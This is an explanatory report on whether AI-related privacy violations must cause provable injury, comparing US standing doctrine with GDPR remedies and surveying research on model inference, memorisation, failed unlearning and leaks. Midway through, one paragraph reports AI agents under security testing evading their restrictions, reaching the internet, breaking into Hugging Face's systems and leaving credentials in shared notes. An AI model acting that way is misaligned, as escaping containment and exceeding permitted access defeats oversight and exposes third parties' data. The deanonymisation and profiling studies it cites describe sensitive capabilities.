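# Must an AI privacy violation cause demonstrable injury to count?

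## What does it mean for a privacy violation to count?

Privacy law governs how companies and public bodies collect, use, keep and disclose information about people. A company can break these rules without anyone losing money, a job or sleep, and lawyers disagree about what should follow. US federal courts turn away people who cannot show a concrete injury. Courts in the European Union compensate people for intangible harms such as fear, but they also require proof of the harm. AI systems often raise this problem because they can work out, store and reveal facts about very large numbers of people with little noticeable effect on those people's lives.

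This report uses one invented case throughout. Ana uses a chatbot to plan her meals. Over a few weeks she asks it about nausea, which cheeses are safe to eat and parental leave at her firm, but she never tells it that she is pregnant. The company's model correctly infers this from her messages, and the company keeps the inference in a profile attached to her account. Because of a fault, the service once shows the inference, with her name, to a stranger, who does nothing with it. Her employer never hears of it, no insurer raises her price and no fraudster calls. Ana does eventually find out, since otherwise there would be no complaint to consider.

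Whether this "counts" depends on which of four questions a person has in mind:

1. Was the company's conduct unlawful?
2. May a regulator punish it?
3. Will a court hear Ana's own complaint?
4. Will Ana be paid?

A privacy violation can count in one sense without counting in the others. A regulator can fine a company even if the people affected receive no compensation, and a judge can hear a claim in full and award no money. Much of the confusion about privacy harm comes from using evidence about one sense to settle a question about another.

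### Violation, injury and downstream harm

A violation is the breach of a privacy rule or right, whether or not it has consequences. An injury is a legally recognised setback to a particular person. It need not involve financial loss, since humiliation can be an injury. Downstream harm, such as a fraud, a refused loan or a lost job, comes later and is what most people picture when they hear of a privacy scandal.

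The US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) contains all three. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold a product that checked consumers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, suffered downstream harm when a Nissan dealership ran a credit check on him and a salesman refused to sell him a car because his name was on a "terrorist list".

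Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the misleading report to potential creditors for 1,853 of them, including Ramirez. The Supreme Court held that everyone in this group was injured because a credit agency had described them to a business as potential terrorists, even though nobody presented evidence of what had happened to the others in the group. The remaining 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent those files to any potential creditor during the seven months at issue. The parties assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in handling these files too, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that these people had not been injured.

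Ana has suffered no downstream harm. If the company broke a rule, she has a violation, and the dispute is over whether she also suffered an injury that falls between a broken rule and downstream harm. The exposure to a stranger makes her case more like those of the 1,853 people whose files were sent. The stored inference alone looks more like the files that were never sent.

Injury can also occur without a violation, so how much something hurts is a poor guide to whether it was unlawful. If Ana's sister guesses the pregnancy and tells their parents before Ana is ready, Ana may mind that far more than she minds the stranger. But the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, does not apply to what a person does in "a purely personal or household activity".

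### The two legal systems

The GDPR applies in every EU member state and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, so an American chatbot company with European users must follow it. It covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which is broad enough to include what a model infers as well as what a user types. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process any personal data. The regulation also prohibits processing health data, which includes data about a pregnancy, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. If no exception covers Ana's company, it broke the regulation by making and keeping the inference, before any stranger saw it. Each member state has a supervisory authority that investigates complaints and enforces the rules, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, issues interpretations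 that bind national courts. The regulation may change. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its negotiating position on amendments in October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which brings the inference about Ana under the regulation.

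The United States instead has a patchwork of laws, with federal statutes that cover particular sectors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which TransUnion was accused of breaking, deals with credit files. The main health privacy law binds doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not usually a chatbot company whose customer mentions feeling sick. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of commerce, and states have filled some of the gaps. IANS, in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), counted 22 state privacy laws in June 2026. A House subcommittee was then debating a Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, that would replace them with one national standard. Backers saw the bill as a sensible extension of the state laws, while opponents saw it as a weak framework that favoured companies, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who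 Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

American statutes also differ on who may enforce them. A private right of action lets ordinary people sue a business for breaking a law. Many state privacy laws don't include one and leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which lets individuals sue over face, voice and fingerprint data, is a well-known exception. In *To maximize consumer protection*, Suresh (2026) argued that Massachusetts should include a private right of action in its future statute. If Ana were American, she would have to show that a law covers what the chatbot company did and lets her enforce it herself before anyone considered her injury.

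### Standing and the merits

Standing is the entitlement to have a US federal court hear a claim. The merits are whether the defendant broke the law and, if so, what it owes. Judges decide the two separately, and a claimant without standing gets no ruling on the merits. In the credit-file case, the Supreme Court expressly took no position on whether TransUnion had violated the statute over the files it never sent out. It held only that those 6,332 people could not sue for damages in federal court. When a federal court throws out a privacy suit for lack of standing, the dismissal therefore does not clear the company. A judge might also accept that the exposure injured Ana but find that no statute forbade it.

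In Europe, Article 79 of the GDPR gives a judicial remedy to any person who "considers that his or her rights under this Regulation have been infringed" by unlawful processing of their data. It doesn't mention damage. To get compensation under Article 82, a claimant must prove damage, among other things. So a European judge who finds that Ana suffered no damage rejects her claim for money, but can still decide whether the company broke the law and whether it must erase the inference. An American federal judge who finds no concrete injury cannot decide either question.

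Some researchers think that access to a court matters to more people than the individual claimant. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argued in *A relationship and not a thing* that developers hold most of the information about how their systems work, and that a regulator who deals only with a developer tends to drift towards the developer's priorities. In their account, lawsuits by the public check this drift. They found that US courts often did not recognise harms done by computation as harms, which weakens this check. They focused on the United States, and their examples predate the current generation of chatbots. The GDPR contains a modest version of the check they wanted. Under Article 78, a person can take the supervisory authority to court if it fails to handle her complaint or gives her no news of it for three months.

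### What a court or a regulator can order

Compensation is money for harm that has already happened. Some American statutes also provide statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that claimants can receive without proving how much they lost. For wilful breaches of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the range is $100 to $1,000. The jury in the TransUnion case awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and a much larger sum in punitive damages, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Claimants seeking statutory damages in federal court must still show that they were injured.

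An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The Supreme Court requires a claimant to show standing separately for each form of relief. A risk of future harm can support an injunction if it is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but the majority found persuasive the argument that risk alone cannot support damages. If the fault that exposed Ana's profile is still there, she may have a better case for an order to fix it than for damages.

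Under the GDPR, Ana can demand that the company erase data it has processed unlawfully, and the supervisory authority can issue a deletion order if the company refuses. She does not have to show that the data harmed her. Erasure may well be worth more to someone in her position than a small cheque, since she probably wants the company to no longer have the information.

A fine punishes the company, and the money goes to the state rather than to Ana. The GDPR lists eleven items for authorities to consider when deciding whether to fine and how much. The damage people suffered is part of one item, along with the gravity and duration of the breach and the number of people affected. An authority could therefore fine the company heavily even if the violation caused no damage. For breaches of the basic principles, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever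 is higher.

### Both systems require more than a breach

EU law requires injury for compensation, although people often say that America requires injury and Europe does not. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for a copy of his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, saying that he habitually made such requests in order to claim money, and he claimed at least €1,000. The Court of Justice of the EU held that refusing access can give rise to compensation, but a breach of the regulation alone is never enough. The claimant must show that he actually suffered damage, "however minimal", that is distinct from the breach. He also gets nothing if his own conduct was the determining cause of the damage.

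The contrast drawn between European and American privacy law probably persists because people compare European regulators, who can act where nobody has suffered damage, with American private lawsuits, where the claimant must have been injured. The contrast is smaller between regulators. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive privacy promise without finding a customer who lost anything by it, and it can act against an unfair practice when injury is likely but has not yet occurred. State attorneys general can enforce their own states' privacy statutes. The Supreme Court treated the general enforcement of federal law as a job for the executive branch, and objected to private claimants doing that job without an injury of their own.

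The two systems differ in the kinds of harm they accept. American federal judges look for a resemblance to harms that American courts have traditionally recognized, and the Supreme Court has named the disclosure of private information as one of them. The Court of Justice accepts the mere loss of control over one's data, even if nobody has misused it, provided the claimant proves that she actually suffered it. Ana has an argument under either test if the company revealed her pregnancy to the stranger. If the company only inferred the pregnancy and stored it, without showing it to anyone, she could still try to prove in Europe that losing control of the fact had damaged her. In an American federal court, she would be seeking damages over information that never left the company's files, and she would have to explain why her case differs from those of the 6,332 people who lost.

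## How can an AI system infer, retain or expose personal information without visible harm?

The company in Ana's case used a model to infer her pregnancy, retained the inference on its servers, and exposed it to a stranger through faulty software. Ana saw none of this happen, and she could prove more about some of these acts than others.

### Inference

A language model learns from large amounts of text which words and facts tend to go together, so nobody has to program it to look for pregnancies. Nausea alone could mean a stomach bug, and plenty of people wonder whether a cheese is safe or how parental leave works at their firm. Few people ask about all three within weeks unless they or someone close to them is expecting a baby. Those topics often appear together in the training text, so the model can combine Ana's clues to infer a likely pregnancy.

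*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. It tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes of the people behind 520 Reddit profiles, including age, location and income. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. After commercial software removed place names from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

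The researchers based these percentages on an answer key they wrote themselves by reading the profiles. They scored the models only on the 1,066 answers they felt quite certain of, out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for 520 people). So GPT-4 mostly agreed with careful human readers about the quarter of attributes that those readers could determine. The study doesn't show how much a model could learn about the rest.

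In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) report similar figures, 86.7% on invented profiles with eight attributes and 84.6% on real Reddit users, for whom they tested only age and sex. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may do better. They mainly wanted to trace each guess back to particular posts. For the typical Reddit user, the posts behind a guess made up about 3% of the user's history. Deleting those posts would protect someone better than deleting the same number at random, but people can't easily tell which ones they are.

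A model can also work out who someone is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, with the identifying details removed. The agent searched the web and named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. These users were not trying to hide, and the researchers say their profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published, and judged that it had identified nine of the scientists.

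It is even easier to profile someone from a name and an affiliation. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiled profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in ten minutes, for less than $3 each. They also described incidents in which AI search tools kept showing people's details, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

If a stranger does this with Ana's public posts, she gets no evidence of it, because nobody sends her a message and nothing changes in her accounts. She could run her own posts through a model, but that would show only that the inference was possible, not that anyone had made it. She is in a better position if a company whose service she uses makes the inference and stores it, because European law lets her ask for a copy.

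### Is it "everything from everything"?

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the conclusion of some privacy scholars that AI can infer any fact about a person from any other, making special legal protection for categories such as health data pointless. They argue that many striking claims about what AI can infer depend on "conceptual overfitting", or forcing a complicated idea onto whatever data happens to be available. For example, a developer might collect the likes and friend counts of social media users who state their party, train a model to find patterns in them, and claim that the model detects political orientation. In their view, the model has found only a resemblance to people who chose a certain label.

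Engelmann and Nissenbaum's objection is strong against systems that supposedly detect depression from the colours in someone's photographs or sexual orientation from a face, but weaker against the Melbourne example, because a hook turn is evidence of where a person drives. Ana's questions are good evidence too. Engelmann and Nissenbaum do accept that AI inference is a problem for laws based only on the type of data. They want legal protection to depend also on who is sharing the information and for what purpose.

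If they are right, company profiles probably contain many false statements, and a false inference can be as hard to see as a true one. If Ana had been asking on behalf of her sister, the company would hold an incorrect health record about Ana. She would have no more reason to suspect it than Sergio Ramirez had to suspect the terrorist alert in his credit file before he tried to buy a car.

### Retention

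A chatbot company can keep what Ana typed in three places: its logs, a memory feature attached to her account, and the model itself.

The simplest way for an AI system to retain personal information is to log conversations. According to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), in autumn 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, while Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. Developers also train later models on these logs. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers, found that the companies hedged with words like "may" but were training on users' chats unless they expressly ruled it out.

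A memory feature stores short notes about the user and adds them to later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users. For 96% of the notes, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. They found health information in the notes of 35% of participants, although OpenAI said in its documentation the system would not store sensitive details unless asked. The researchers used another model to sort the notes, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time, so the health figure is approximate.

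Personal information is hardest to inspect when it is stored in a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Sometimes the model can then reproduce a passage word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. The range is wide partly because researchers measure memorisation by getting the text back out, and some memorised text never appears. Repetition in the training data generally makes memorisation more likely, but *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of times a personal detail appeared was a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce it. A model may therefore retain someone's address even if it appeared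 in the data only a few times.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

Suppose Ana's company trains a model on her messages and later deletes them at her request. The deletion changes the training files but not the model's parameters, which the company set before she asked. An engineer can't find the parameters that encode her pregnancy and set them to zero, because the same parameters also help the model do everything else. The company could train a new model without her messages, but doing that for every request would be prohibitively expensive.

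Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result by altering the finished model. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to memorise the year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of the records. After one method, the model produced nonsense when asked for the postcodes, but the researchers, playing an auditor with full access to the model's internals, recovered up to 97% of them. The method had made the right answers very unlikely to appear without removing them from the model.

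*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods for removing private information from a model, partly using real emails from the energy company Enron. Most of the methods mainly changed the model's final layers and left private information in the middle layers, where a little further training could bring it back. Ordinary tests can miss this. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a good score on the standard measures can create "a false sense of security" because those measures use straightforward questions.

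How much this matters to Ana depends on who has the model. The company has the access that Hu and colleagues gave their auditor, which a stranger typing into a chatbot doesn't have. If the company publishes the model for download, everyone has that access. Lawyers disagree about whether a model that holds personal data in this way is itself personal data.

Ana can get decent evidence about logs and memory notes. Dash and colleagues obtained their material from people who had used their GDPR right of access, and she could make the same request. She would learn much less about the model's parameters. If the model produced her phone number, that would be useful evidence if she could rule out a web search or a lucky guess. If it didn't, she still wouldn't know whether the parameters contained the number. Researchers can check a model's output against its training text only when the developer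 has published that text, and most developers have not.

### Exposure

Chatbots seem to rarely recite personal information, such as a stranger's medical history, in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models with public training data. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were long word-for-word copies of training text, compared with 14 to 52 in tests designed to draw that text out. The models also copied a lot when given no prompt, but most of that was software licences, code and templates. The study did not measure personal data separately, and even rare leaks could be frequent on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

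Several well-known leaks came from a software bug or sharing features rather than memorisation. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, which is close to what happened to Ana. In July 2025 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link turned up in Google searches. The users had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, many apparently without realising what it meant, and OpenAI withdrew the option. A month later, shared conversations from Grok, xAI's chatbot, also turned up in search results.

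*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that did not depend on a careless user. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when they got around their restrictions, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents retrieved a small amount of private information, and some left login details in a shared store of notes, where agents working on other tasks found them. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data, and the customers had no way to find out for themselves.

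Chatbots also expose personal information during routine use. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what left the browser. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company. Fifteen passed on the conversation's address or identifier, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that replays what visitors do on a website. Private modes reduced the tracking considerably. The researchers could see what the outside companies received but not what the companies did with it.

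An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the records of invented users, including signs of one sensitive fact such as diabetes or pregnancy, and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. Another model, playing the recipient, tried to guess the fact from the reply. When told to protect privacy, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google named the fact less than 1% of the time, but the recipient still worked it out in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases. If Ana's assistant asks a dinner host for pasteurised food and non-alcoholic drinks, the host may well guess that she is pregnant. The scoring favoured the recipient, which had three guesses at each of five replies and needed only one to be correct. With a single guess per reply, it succeeded in between 13% and 21% of cases.

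Ana could read the messages her assistant sent, search the web for her own shared chats, and record her browser's traffic as Jazlan and colleagues did, but she can't watch data move between companies' servers. She mostly depends on the company to tell her about a leak like the one to the stranger. The GDPR requires it to do so only when the breach is likely to put her at high risk, so she is least likely to hear about the leaks that seem least harmful.

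### Why the harm may be invisible

Sometimes no harm is visible because there is none. The stranger who saw Ana's name forgot it by lunchtime, and no harm will follow later. Whether the company still wronged her is a moral question that measuring consequences can't settle.

Harm can also occur years after a person posts something. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used dated from 2012 to 2016, years before any model could analyze them so easily. A person who wrote under a pseudonym then may have judged the risk correctly at the time. Work by Lermen and colleagues suggests that the people behind some such accounts can now be identified, although they have done nothing new and received no warning. A court that looks for damage in the year of the violation could easily find none.

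The harm to each person may also be so small that nobody has much reason to look for it. Jazlan and colleagues counted 47 outside companies receiving data from the 20 chatbots. If one of those companies uses somebody's health question to choose their adverts, that person loses a little privacy and probably nothing else. The total loss across millions of people might be large, but none of these studies measures it.

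The hardest cases are those where a person suffers a real loss but can't trace it to any one system. If Ana's insurer does raise her price, the information might have come from the chatbot company, a pharmacy, a shop's loyalty card or an advertising network, and the insurer may not know which.

KC and colleagues built their account of privacy harm around chains like this. They call a harm "compositional" if it meets three conditions. Each step must be lawful by itself, and removing any one step would have prevented the harm. The chain as a whole must also carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person. The idea of norms comes from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by whether it suits the setting it came from.

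The last condition excludes Ana's case, because an inference that sits in a profile and affects nothing is not a compositional harm, even if making it was improper. Ana's privacy may have been violated without harming her, whereas KC and colleagues describe harm that arises even though no single step is a violation. Their argument is legal and philosophical, and they leave open which combinations do the most damage in practice.

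In KC and colleagues' main example, a cancer survivor lives in a country where the law allows people not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature keeps a note. Later the survivor asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance form. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software reads the form and rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues consider the objection that the chatbot broke the rule against using data for a new purpose, and reply that the company's stated purpose, "personalised assistance", was broad enough to cover both conversations. The chatbot company and the insurer never exchanged data. If the survivor challenged the price, the insurer could point to a form that the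 survivor had submitted.

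## Why do US federal courts require a concrete injury?

The requirement comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which gives federal judges the power to decide "cases" and "controversies". Article III doesn't define either word or mention injury. The Supreme Court takes them to mean the kind of dispute that courts traditionally settled, in which somebody asks a judge to redress or prevent an injury. Justice Antonin Scalia described the role of courts that way in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), and said that judges otherwise have no authority to revise what the rest of the government does. On this reading, someone who only wants a company to obey the law can't sue in federal court.

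### The three-part test

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior about projects that might threaten endangered animals. The Interior Department had decided that this duty covered only projects in the United States or on the high seas. The Act allowed "any person" to sue, and an environmental group sued to extend the duty to projects abroad. Two of the group's members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where endangered animals lived, and said they hoped to go back some day, but neither had booked a trip.

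The Court held that they could not sue. A claimant in federal court must show three things:

1. **Injury in fact.** The injury must be concrete, must affect the claimant personally, and must have happened already or be imminent.
2. **Causation.** The injury must be traceable to what the defendant did.
3. **Redressability.** A ruling for the claimant must be likely to remedy the injury.

The two travellers failed on the first part because they could not say when, if ever, the loss of the animals would affect them. Ana could fail on the others. If her insurer raised her price, the lost money would plainly be an injury, but she would still have to trace the increase to the chatbot company. If she asked for an order to delete data that the company had already deleted, the order would not help her. Most privacy cases, though, depend on whether the injury was concrete or imminent enough.

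### Feared surveillance

In 2008 Congress let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without court approval for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to likely targets challenged the law. They said the government would probably intercept their conversations, and that some were already paying to fly abroad and talk in person instead.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending," and this one depended on several steps. The government would have to target one of the claimants' contacts, use the new law rather than some other power, get the surveillance court's approval, intercept something, and catch a conversation with one of the claimants. The majority also held that buying plane tickets did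 not give the claimants standing, because otherwise people could create standing by spending money in response to a feared harm. In a footnote, the majority conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

Four months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents that showed how extensively the agency was using the law. The claimants could not have proved this in February because the government kept it secret. They had argued that if they couldn't sue, perhaps nobody could, but the majority answered that this was no reason to find standing. Ana similarly can't prove what the parameters of the company's model contain, and under *Clapper* her inability to find out does not reduce what she has to prove.

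### A false profile

Spokeo ran a search engine for information about people. Its profile of Thomas Robins described him as a married father in his fifties with a good job and a graduate degree. Robins said all of this was wrong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that supply such profiles to employers to take reasonable care over their accuracy. Solove (2016) noted in *When Is a Person Harmed by a Privacy Violation?* that potential employers used Spokeo's profiles. Robins, who was unemployed, argued that his profile made him look overqualified.

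The appeals court let Robins sue because Spokeo had allegedly violated his own rights under the Act. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court sent the case back by six votes to two. The majority said the appeals court had asked whether the injury was personal to Robins but not whether it was concrete, meaning that it actually existed. A concrete injury can be intangible, and judges should consult both history and the views of Congress to identify one. But people don't automatically have a concrete injury just because Congress gave them a right and let them sue over it. A "bare procedural violation" may do no harm, and the majority gave the example of a profile with the wrong zip code.

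The appeals court then decided that Robins did have a concrete injury, because errors about someone's job and education matter more than a wrong postcode. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles, the Supreme Court had given other courts little guidance, and they had reached inconsistent results in privacy and data breach suits.

### TransUnion and the unsent files

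The Supreme Court gave a more definite answer in 2021, in Sergio Ramirez's case about the false terrorist-list alerts. Ramirez had more to complain about than most of the 8,185 people he represented. The question the Court agreed to consider described his injuries as atypical and mentioned his embarrassment in front of his family and a holiday he cancelled. The jury had nevertheless awarded everyone the same amount, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

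Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, asked whether each claimant's harm had a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts had traditionally recognised. The match does not have to be exact. Physical injury and lost money easily qualify. Intangible harms can also qualify, and he listed damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion, which means prying into someone's private affairs.

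For the 1,853 people whose files TransUnion had sent to businesses, the US Supreme Court compared the alert to defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. TransUnion objected that the alert was literally true because it called each person only a "potential match". Kavanaugh replied that labelling someone a potential terrorist was close enough to defamation.

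The other 6,332 could not rely on defamation, which requires the defendant to communicate the statement to someone else. Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The claimants argued that TransUnion's employees and the firms that printed its letters had seen the information. The majority said this argument came too late and would have failed anyway, because many courts had not traditionally treated circulation within a company as publication.

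The class also complained about TransUnion's letters. When people asked for their files, the company mailed the terrorist-list information separately, without a required summary of their rights. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the rules on these letters exist so that people can find and correct errors before a business sees them. Only Ramirez could sue over the letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them or been harmed by them.

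Whether someone was among the 1,853 or the 6,332 depended partly on luck. TransUnion had been equally careless with all of them, but the first group were the people whose files a business requested during a particular seven-month period. That mostly depended on whether they happened to be looking for credit then.

### Risk in claims for damages and injunctions

The 6,332 class members also argued that the alerts had put them at risk. *Spokeo* had said that a risk of real harm could sometimes be concrete. Kavanaugh replied that *Spokeo* had relied for this on *Clapper*, in which the claimants wanted an injunction. An injunction can prevent harm, so it makes sense to grant one to somebody who is only in danger. To show why damages are different, Kavanaugh imagined a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver. If the driver never hits her, the driver owes her no damages.

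He wrote that a claimant can still recover damages if the risk turns into harm, or if exposure to the risk causes a separate injury, such as distress. The majority took no position on whether such distress would be enough, since the 6,332 class members had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

The majority also thought it too speculative that TransUnion would have sent out the remaining files. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sent out 23% of the files in seven months, which supports her point. According to the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*, she agreed that Article III requires a concrete injury but would have counted a risk of harm as one.

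Beske, a law professor at American University, criticises this part of the ruling in the *William & Mary Law Review*. She says that as recently as 2004 the Court left it to Congress to decide whether plaintiffs had to prove actual damage. Legislators have long used fixed payments to discourage dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone, and in her view the Court prevented this by making its own value judgement about risk. In the reckless driver example, the woman ahead of him may deserve no money, but a legislature might reasonably want him to pay somebody. It can no longer do this by letting the people he endangered sue him in federal court, though it could still have the government fine him.

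### The Court's reasons

The main justification for requiring a concrete injury is the separation of powers. The Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the law, and in *Lujan* Scalia argued that Congress could not give this job to the courts by letting any member of the public sue an agency for breaking the law. Kavanaugh extended the argument to suits against private companies. He argued that the government has to choose which violations to pursue and voters can punish it for choosing badly, but private claimants and their lawyers are not accountable to the public for the cases they bring.

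Kavanaugh illustrated this with a factory in Maine that breaks a federal pollution law. A neighbour whose land it pollutes can sue, but a person in Hawaii whom the pollution never reaches cannot, even if Congress passes a law authorising anyone in the country to sue. Without the injury rule, he warned, Congress could let "virtually any citizen" claim statutory damages from "virtually any defendant".

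This is a practical worry as well as a constitutional one because the sums can be so large. If a chatbot company broke a rule once for each of its 100 million American users, and the law set damages at $100 per violation, it would owe $10 billion even if nobody had noticed. But Congress can limit damages itself. Its debt collection law, for instance, caps class action damages, apart from actual losses, at $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less.

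The argument about the executive is strongest for laws that protect the public in general, such as the Endangered Species Act. It is weaker for credit files. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people sue over their own files, not other people's, and that looks much less like taking over the president's job. The argument is also awkward in a case like *Clapper*, where the executive was accused of breaking the law and was unlikely to enforce it against itself.

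### Private and public rights

Justice Clarence Thomas based his dissent in the TransUnion case on this difference. Although he is among the Court's most conservative members, its three liberals joined him. He argued that judges at the time of the founding asked whose right the defendant had violated. A private right, such as the right to keep strangers off one's land, belongs to a particular person. A landowner could sue a trespasser who had done no damage. A public right belongs to the whole community, and someone who sued over a blocked highway had to show that the blockage had harmed him in particular.

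The same distinction applied to rights that legislators had just created, a point Solove and Citron emphasise in *Standing and Privacy Harms* by quoting Thomas's dissent. The first Congress's 1790 copyright law let authors recover a fixed sum from people who copied their work, without proving a loss. Thomas thought that the Fair Credit Reporting Act also created private rights, because the company owes the duty of accuracy to each consumer, so in his view all 8,185 consumers could sue. Defenders of Wildlife would probably still have lost, because the government did not owe the group's members the duty to consult about endangered animals.

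The majority replied that lawyers began to use the phrase "injury in fact" only in the twentieth century because Congress had rarely let unharmed people sue before then. It also said that Thomas would largely leave Congress to decide what Article III means. The second reply has some force because Congress can word almost any regulation as a right belonging to each individual. Thomas's test would then need a way to prevent a right to clean air, for example, from becoming a private right of every American.

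Both sides can explain trespass, so it does little to decide between them. Under the majority's test, a landowner whose land is undamaged still has a concrete injury because courts have always heard such claims. The two sides disagree about new rights. Thomas would let Congress create a private right that resembles nothing in the old law, but the majority would let people enforce such a right in federal court only if its violation caused a harm similar to one that courts have traditionally recognised. The 1790 copyright law gives Thomas some support, but copyright is a form of property, and American law has not generally treated facts about people as their property.

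Kavanaugh's test, which is based on tradition, applies awkwardly to privacy because American courts began to recognise invasion of privacy as a wrong only in the early twentieth century. A judge applying the test in 1890 would have had trouble finding precedents for the disclosure and intrusion claims that Kavanaugh called traditional. The majority did allow Congress to protect people from harms that already exist in the real world but that the law had previously ignored, though it did not explain how a judge should recognise such a harm without a precedent.

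The ruling has critics on both sides of American politics. The privacy law scholars Solove and Citron argued that the Court had essentially nullified an important way to enforce many privacy statutes. *TransUnion, Article III, and Expanding the Judicial Role* (2022), published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, argued that elected representatives should identify people's rights and forbid conduct that violates them.

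The majority's argument is stronger for duties owed to everyone, but Thomas's is stronger for duties that a company owes to a particular person about that person's own data. Federal judges must follow the majority on both.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court has not changed the test since, and does not appear to have agreed to reconsider it. In 2025 it heard argument on whether a judge may approve a class action that includes uninjured people, a question it had left open in the TransUnion case, but it dismissed the case without answering. Several rulings in 2026 applied the existing test, with mixed results for claimants.

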